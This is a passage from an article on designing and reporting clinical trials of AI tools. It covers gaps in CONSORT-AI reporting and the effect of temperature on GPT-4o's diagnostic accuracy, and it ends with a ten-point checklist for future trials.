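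Ko and colleagues also want reports to include details that CONSORT-AI does not request, such as the instructions given to the model, which only 27% of reports provided. They also want reports to state the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary at random. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases 250 times each. When the cases included physical examination results, its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at the lowest temperature and 89.4% of the time at a higher one.

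A completely reported trial can still be poorly designed. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist, asks users how they feel after a week and describes all of this fully could satisfy every item on a reporting checklist. Researchers have to make the important design choices before they recruit anyone.

### A checklist for the next trial

1. Name the decision the trial should inform, and give the control group what people would otherwise use.
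2. Decide which part of the AI's effect matters, and add a group that isolates it.
3. Choose an outcome that matters to the person, or one that good evidence shows leads to it.
4. Calculate the sample size, allowing for clustering, dropout and AI use in the control group.
5. Register the outcomes, subgroups and analysis before the first person joins, and secure the right to publish.
6. Record the model's version, instructions and settings, and save the conversations with consent.
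7. Record AI use and specific actions in every group.
8. Follow up everyone, including people who stop using the AI.
9. Report the effect of assignment first, and a complier effect only if the action was the same in every group and the AI could not affect the outcome in other ways.
10. Plan how to add the next model before the current one is out of date.
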